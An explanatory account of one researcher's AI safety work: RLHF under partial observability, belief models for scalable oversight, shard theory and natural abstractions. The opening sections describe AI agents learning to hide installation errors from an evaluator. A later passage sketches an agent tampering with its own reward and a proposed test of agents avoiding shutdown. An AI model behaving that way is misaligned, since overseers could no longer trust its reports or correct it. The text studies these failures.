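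In a second task, the feedback leaves no ambiguity about what the evaluator values. The AI installs a package called NumPy, and by default the log shows only failures, so a silent log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the AI skipped it. The evaluator's ratings of the other logs determine the value of skipping. If the evaluator thinks success and skipping are equally likely after a silent log, and rates that log 2.5 points above the value of skipping, then a silent success must be worth 5 points more than skipping. The AI can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter.

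Lang and colleagues tried both tasks with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. They set r, and the corresponding penalty for the long log, to 1. They fitted a reward model to the evaluator's choice probabilities and computed the best policy under that model. They repeated each setting ten times and got the same outcome every time.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the known belief |
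|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempts it openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skips it | Installs with the default log (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Installs with the long log | Installs with the default log (best) |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and it showed both failures in the third row. Using the known belief worked in three of the four settings. The authors attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the theory predicts an ambiguity there too. The environments are tiny and the evaluator is artificial, so the results mostly confirm that the mathematics is right.

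Nobody knows B exactly for real people, but Lang also proved that small mistakes about B cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns, as long as there is no ambiguity. The bound on these mistakes weakens as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Emmons and Davis Foote conceived the project in parallel, and Lang proposed a key shift in it. Lang found the first mathematical examples of the two failures and proved the ambiguity theorem, the robustness theorem and the result that ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs. Foote proved the central theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification, and defined the two terms with Emmons.

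### Modelling beliefs about features

People who read a log don't form a probability distribution over every sequence of states the computer could have gone through. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore replaced these distributions with beliefs about *features*, the higher-level properties that people care about. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Lang developed the ideas, proved the results and wrote the paper, with guidance from Forré.

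A human belief model describes how strongly each feature is present in each possible behaviour, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present in each thing they see. It may also restrict which values the evaluator could plausibly have. The true return is the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, calculated with the strengths they believe are present. If the developers know the model, they can work out the values from the ratings and then apply them to what really happened.

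In one of the paper's examples, a child named Alice rates four stories. The first contains one unit each of rule-breaking and moral lessons, and Alice gives it −3. The second has one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons and gets 1. The third has one unit each of scariness and moral lessons and gets 0. The fourth has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons and gets 4. The second and fourth ratings imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to Alice and moral lessons −1, so scariness is worth 1 and rule-breaking −2. These four ratings are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story made from these features.

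A belief model is *complete* if the ratings always determine the true returns in this way. This holds if the feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator attributes to what they see. The evaluator may therefore make mistakes, but they must not miss a feature entirely. If they read several pieces of code and never notice a security vulnerability, their ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and the inferred return function may even reward them. Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that they do notice solves this, even if they still miss another one, provided the developers know which one they missed. This example goes beyond the earlier paper because the evaluator sees all of the code but does not fully understand it.

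Developers do not know which features an evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré address this problem with the idea of *covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the other allows. If a model is complete and covers the true one, any values in it that fit the ratings give the correct returns, so developers do not need to know the true model.

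They illustrate this with symmetry, the subject of Lang's earlier work on neural networks. A robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator, watching from below, cannot tell the upper row from the lower. A reward function could reward pressing the button in one arrangement and punish it in the mirror image, and the reward and punishment would cancel out in the evaluator's ratings. If the developers allow only reward functions that treat rotated and mirrored arrangements alike, this ambiguity disappears.

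For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers would give a foundation model what the evaluator saw and fit a linear function from its internal activations to the evaluator's ratings. They would then give the model a full record of the AI's behaviour and apply the same function to its activations to get the return.

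This requires a linear translation from the model's internal features to the evaluator's concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which map a model's activations linearly to features that people can interpret, are some evidence that one exists. The natural abstractions hypothesis would be another reason to hope so. The first step also needs a version of the model with the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. It also looks like the weakest, because models sometimes represent the truth internally while outputting something false, so a prompt might change what a model writes without changing what it represents.

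Their theory also takes the evaluator's way of choosing or rating as given. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), whom Lang and Forré cite, instead studied how to get evaluators to choose in the way the theory assumes. Emmons and colleagues (2024) extended assistance games to people who see only part of the situation, but assumed those people form rational beliefs.

The proposal is most plausible where the evaluator's only problem is missing information. The model then needs no artificial blind spots, and the method differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model is trained on just what the evaluator saw. In the installation example, that would be the log without the hidden error. After training, the reward model would be given the full record. It would have to score a hidden failure as bad because it had learned the evaluator's dislike of failures and concealment from other logs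 where both were visible. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, but they suggest comparing this version with ordinary RLHF, a test that would take fairly few resources.

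## Arguments on LessWrong about shard theory, natural abstractions and academia

Lang and Forré's proposal requires AI systems whose internal concepts translate easily into human ones. Lang had already spent the winter of 2022–23 on two related theories. Shard theory is about how training gives an agent its values, and the natural abstractions hypothesis is about which concepts the agent learns.

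### What a reward is "about"

Shard theory starts from how people come to care about things. In an example from CHAI, someone sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. If this happens often enough, it produces a "friendship" shard, which influences decisions in similar situations. The person ends up caring about friends rather than the reward centre. Pope and Turner expect reinforcement learning to shape AI agents in much the same way, so an agent may not end up wanting reward.

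In *A Short Dialogue on the Meaning of Reward Functions* (November 2022), Lang and colleagues explored the limits of this idea. Lang played devil's advocate and suggested that the reward might not matter at all. If an agent is rewarded only for winning a board game, but the other players are people who cooperate only with friendly players, training makes the agent friendly even though the reward function contains nothing about friendliness. One could object that the agent is friendly only as a means to winning and will stop being friendly once it has enough power. Still playing devil's advocate, Lang answered that training strengthens friendly behaviour just as much whether or not it is only a means to winning.

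Pope replied that the label on a reward does not matter. If the designer changes the reward to "win and be nice", every game still gets the same reward, because nobody in this environment can win without being nice. Pope also saw no real boundary between the reward function and the environment, since together they determine which behaviour training strengthens. Grietzer thought the distinction was still useful for experimenters who want to change one while keeping the other fixed.

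Pope's argument holds only as long as the agent can never win by being nasty. Once the agent is strong enough to win without help, only one of the two rewards still favours being nice. Speaking for himself rather than in the role, Lang raised a similar doubt, that powerful people often lose much of their morality.

### Ten claims of shard theory

In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Lang argued that shard theory is a collection of claims that people should judge separately, so asking whether someone agrees with the theory is confused. The post discusses ten of these claims, six of which do not need the concept of a shard.

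| Claim | Lang's view | Main reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| People learn most of their values during their lives | Tentatively agrees | People value things that did not exist when the brain evolved, such as photographs, but evolution may have built in tricks that are hard to copy |
| Alignment researchers should study how people get their values | Agrees | The human brain is the only known system that cares about things like happiness |
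| The whole training process determines an agent's behaviour, not just what would maximise reward | Agrees | Some training processes might still find ways to tamper with the reward |
| Rewards are tools for shaping agents, so they need not be safe to maximise | Undecided | A reward that is safe to maximise may hold up better as AI gets stronger |
| Training produces agents that act, not agents that try to please an internal grader | Undecided | Some algorithms, such as MuZero, seem to search for actions with a high predicted value |
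| Advanced agents may not simply reason backwards from outcomes | Undecided | It is unclear what exactly the claim is |
| Shards are context-dependent computations that helped to get reward in the past | Tentatively agrees | This is closer to a definition than to a prediction |
| Only a few shards are active at a time, and their influences add up | Undecided | Researchers would have to look inside trained networks |
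| Shards use a model of the world to pursue coherent plans together | Undecided | The claim is too informal to test easily |
| Shards may eventually bargain their way to a single utility function | Undecided | The claim is far ahead of both theory and evidence |

Lang explained his worry about tampering with a story that depends on eight conditions. Among other things, the agent would have to be very curious, understand that it is undergoing reinforcement learning, and be able to change its own recorded reward. Its curiosity would also have to suppress the thought that changing the reward might change its goals. Lang admitted that a story with so many conditions is fragile, but he found each condition reasonable. He therefore asked for reasons why training "cannot possibly" find such behaviour. A commenter who mostly agreed with the post called this too strong, because exploration is random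 and nobody can rule out bad luck. It seems better to ask only for an argument that the behaviour is very unlikely.

The same commenter corrected the claim about graders, explaining that some agents do contain one. AlphaZero, for example, evaluates chess positions while it plans its moves, but its planning is about things like putting pressure on the opponent's queen, not about the grader. After another commenter made a similar correction, Lang acknowledged misunderstanding Turner on this point. The first commenter also expected advanced AIs to care about outcomes, because a shard steers best when it responds to the consequences of actions.

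Turner conceded that "theory" may have been the wrong name, since shard theory did not yet make precise predictions. But he informally predicted that an agent trained in mazes whose exit is always somewhere in the right half may learn a habit of going right, instead of only searching for the exit. Lang had asked for testable claims like this one, which an experimenter can check by moving the exit.

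Lang later moved somewhat closer to the older picture of AI as a goal-maximiser. In a late 2024 comment, Lang called "heuristics activated in different contexts" a very broad prediction that would fit even extremely goal-driven people. Lang added that the more powerful heuristics might try to preserve themselves, so a superintelligence could look more and more like a maximiser.

Four months before the shutdown tests with van der Weij and Lermen, Lang proposed an experiment to test whether agents that have learned to accept shutdown would find ways to avoid it. The proposal earned an honourable mention at the AI Alignment Awards.

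### The natural abstractions hypothesis

Any mind has to ignore most of the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that very different minds will keep track of roughly the same small part of it. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not where each of its hairs is, because noise drowns out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. A vet or a robot has different goals but would find the same summary useful. Wentworth adds that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work.

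Some direct evidence also supports the idea. People often learn a new concept from one or two examples, which would be hard if countless other concepts fitted equally well. Researchers have found a representation of trees in image-generating networks and human chess concepts in AlphaZero. If Wentworth is right, people should be able to recognise many of the concepts inside an advanced AI. In the best case, human values are among them, and alignment mostly means pointing the AI at the right concept.

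Lang won a LessWrong prize in January 2023 for reviews of two of Wentworth's posts on abstraction. That March, Lawrence Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of the whole research programme. They discussed it with Wentworth, wrote out two of his proofs in full and explained where they disagreed with him. Jenner wrote most of the text and Lang most of the mathematics. Nate Soares, who had found Wentworth's technical ideas oversold, gave the review a prize.

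The authors divide the hypothesis into nine claims. The first five are about the world and the minds in it, and the other four propose a mathematical description. A spinning gear illustrates most of them:

- The world allows short summaries that still predict well.
- Most minds draw on the same small pool of information. One may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the jiggling of a single atom.
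- This pool contains fairly distinct concepts. Minds use speed and temperature, not an arbitrary mixture of the two.
- A general mind can learn any of these concepts when it needs to, as people do when they first see snow.
- Humans and machine learning models are both among these minds.
- Natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, which one can recover from many separate parts of a system. Any small patch of the gear reveals how fast the gear is turning.
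- Redundancy has an exact definition. One version redraws each part at random, given all the others, and keeps doing so. Whatever survives is redundant.
- Most information is not redundant.
- The reason is that influences spread locally, and noise and chaos soon garble most of them.

### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem can be illustrated by the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message X₀ is two fair coin flips, A and B, and each player passes on A correctly but changes B 10% of the time. After t players, B is still right with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, which is 90% after one player and 55% after ten. This probability approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing, so only the information about A remains far down the line.

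The theorem covers any chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … in which each link depends on earlier ones only through the link just before it. Someone who sees only X_t should assign the distribution P(X₀|X_t) to the original message. According to the theorem, this distribution converges as t grows.

The proof starts from the mutual information I(X₀;X_t), which measures how much link t reveals about the original. It cannot rise along the chain or fall below 0, so it must approach a limit. In the example, it starts at 2 bits, falls to about 1.53 after one player and 1.01 after ten, and approaches 1 bit.

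Late in the chain, the loss between link t and any later link t+k is therefore almost zero. This loss is

I(X₀;X_t) − I(X₀;X_{t+k}) = I(X₀;X_t|X_{t+k}),

where the right-hand side is what the earlier link adds for somebody who already knows the later one. Since it adds almost nothing,

P(X₀|X_t, X_{t+k}) ≈ P(X₀|X_{t+k}).

But once the earlier link is known, the later one adds nothing about X₀, because all its information about X₀ came through the earlier link. So the left-hand side also equals P(X₀|X_t) exactly. The beliefs about X₀ given either link are therefore almost the same, however far apart the links are.

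Wentworth concluded that information is either conserved perfectly or lost completely in the long run, and that the conserved information is a good place to look for abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the theorem showed much less.

### What the review criticised

One problem is that everyday concepts apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but not to anyone in another galaxy. In the telephone example, B is still 82% reliable after two players, so at short distances there is no clean division between information that survives and information that is lost.

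A second problem is that the theory measures information without accounting for how a mind represents it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one AI stores a concept plainly and another stores the output of such a function applied to it, both have the same information, but nobody could in practice recover the concept from the second version. This criticism is the most relevant to Lang's later work, because a theorem about shared information cannot provide the linear translation that Lang and Forré need.

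The definitions also depend on how one divides up a system. Suppose two particles are always close together, somewhere on a line. One can tell roughly where one particle is from the position of the other, so the positions share information. But one could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities may share no information. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

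Other criticisms concerned the gap between Wentworth's proofs and his claims. No theorem showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that these abstractions are distinct from each other, or that they are short, but Wentworth had called the claim about short summaries "basically proven". He had started the theory to prepare for experiments, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major ones. Existing research on neural networks was mixed. Different image networks often learn similar features, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found in 2023 that networks with the same architecture and data order can learn different ones.

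Lang's part of the mathematics shows the risk of leaving proofs informal. Lang proved a theorem about large systems in which each part interacts with only a few others. If a short summary contains all the system's information about its underlying parameters, most of the system follows an especially convenient kind of probability distribution. Wentworth had hoped to use this to show that natural abstractions are simple to work with. He then told the reviewers that his proof connecting the theorem to natural abstractions was wrong, and that he was 80% confident the connection itself was false. Lang's theorem still holds, but it may have little to do with abstractions.

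### Wentworth's reply and later work

Wentworth accepted the criticisms about representations and finite distances, which he said he was already working on, and admitted he had been overexcited about the claim he had called basically proven. He rejected the criticism about dividing up a system. He argued that physical influence is local, so the physical world gives a reason to prefer variables that describe small neighbouring regions. One of the reviewers answered that a midpoint and a set of distances are a reasonable description for a large number of particles too. That seems right, and locality alone does not determine which variables to use.

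They also disagreed about method. Wentworth didn't want to formalise ideas before he had found the right form for them, and he thought academic habits lead researchers to favour work that is easy to defend over finding the truth quickly. The reviewer agreed about academia but thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected, which is some evidence for the reviewer's view.

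Wentworth's later theory of natural latents answers some of the criticisms. *Natural abstractions*, a page from a survey of AI safety research, lists *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, among the main results. *Natural Latents* considers two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. In the gear example, X₁ and X₂ are two patches of the gear, and Λ is its speed, which can be worked out from either patch alone. The second agent might have a hidden variable M that fully explains why the patches are related, so that they are independent once M is known.

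Given M, the value of Λ calculated from X₁ must then be independent of the value calculated from X₂. These are the same number, and a number can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. M therefore determines Λ, so whatever concepts the second agent uses must include the speed of the gear.

This works for finite systems, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for small errors, which largely answers the criticisms about infinite distances and missing proofs. If their conditions hold, the theorems also give a reason for different minds to share concepts. But the theorem does not show that actual training leads to such variables. It still assumes a division into X₁ and X₂, and M might determine Λ only through a calculation nobody could carry out. The criticisms about variables and representations therefore remain. For experimental evidence, the survey lists *The Platonic Representation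 Hypothesis*, in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that large networks increasingly represent data in similar ways. Their argument supports the idea of shared concepts, but not Wentworth's particular account of them.

Lang also worked on a related problem with Scott Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer, Magdalena Wache and others in *Factored space models* (2024). The usual causal diagrams work poorly when some variables are exact functions of others, as when the motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature. A factored space model starts from independent basic factors and treats every variable, detailed or abstract, as a function of them. Two variables are structurally independent if they depend on separate factors. In the earlier example of two coin flips and their xor, the xor is statistically independent of each flip if the coins are fair, but not if they are biased. It is not structurally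 independent of either flip, because it depends on both coins. The paper's main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors.

The review is still a standard introduction to Wentworth's ideas. A later reviewer on LessWrong added that the programme needs more learning theory, since what minds can learn depends on how much data and computation they have. In a retrospective, one of the authors stood by the criticisms but doubted that the post had achieved much, mainly because people now discussed natural abstractions less. The author regretted not saying more sharply that Wentworth's writing was far too optimistic, which was the central disagreement. The survey estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time.

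### Academia and mentorship

Lang wrote *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* quickly on a train in August 2023, just after public interest in AI risk had risen sharply. He argued that most people who might now want to do safety research were in academia, and that new funders would mostly support academic research because it is the normal thing to fund. He therefore expected universities' share of the field to grow, probably faster than that of companies. He offered as weak evidence that one faculty member at Amsterdam was planning a course that would include scalable oversight, and that at least four others there were reading about existential risk.

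If the forecast was right, researchers would have to put their best ideas into papers, since few academics read forums. The effect on the value of a PhD was less clear, because an academic career in alignment would become easier but academic-style work would also be less neglected.

Few commenters disputed the growth, but they doubted that it would help much with the most serious risks. One said that papers at computer science conferences need a method that works or a theory that explains something already observed. This commenter therefore expected academics to study things like getting chatbots to refuse to explain bomb-making, or hazard analysis for aircraft with AI components, rather than how to align a fully autonomous agent. Another replied that getting AI to do reliably what its trainers want would already be a huge win. A third expected most academic work to be irrelevant to extinction,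 but thought that perhaps 0.05% of it could be critical because academia is so large.

A later commenter asked how growth in academia and industry had compared. That is the right test, but the thread contains no figures, and the answer would depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. The evidence from 2026 is anecdotal and does not show that academia's share has grown. The Fields Institute's course shows that mathematicians at universities are interested, while MATS and Iliad train researchers outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that built its own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

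Lang has also defended one of those strengths, the several years of mentorship that a PhD offers. In a comment, Lang argued that this much time is probably often necessary to develop good research taste, and noted that MATS scholars often meet a mentor every week, but only for a limited time.

### Comments on AI progress

Lang argued that research on proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, can shorten AI timelines, although some alignment researchers consider it safe. Lang's reason was that developers can use what they learn from it to make general models better at reasoning. As evidence, Lang cited Google DeepMind's work on AlphaProof, during which the company also tested a system that reasoned about olympiad problems in ordinary language. Lang also cited a tweet by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, but admitted that its meaning was unclear. Neither example shows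 how much general models gained from the work on formal proofs, though the mechanism is plausible.

In another comment, Lang concluded from partial observability that a perfectly designed reward is impossible unless there are limits on what the AI can physically do.

In a quick take from late 2024, Lang responded to reports that scaling up language models was bringing smaller gains. Lang suspected that developers were scaling the wrong thing. Models learned to predict a fixed collection of text, but to act well they need to predict the effects of their own actions. Lang expected scaling to drive further progress if developers could train models on continuing interactions with users and the world, but added that a brief conversation could overturn this view.

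Around the same time, Lang wondered whether Anthropic was partly responsible for speeding up the international AI race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for an "entente", in which democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to secure their position. Lang asked how winning the race would lead to lasting security, given that Amodei expected physical obstacles to slow what AI could do in the world. Lang also asked what would happen if the leading side found that it could not safely go further. It would then need China's cooperation, which would be harder to get after a race than before one.
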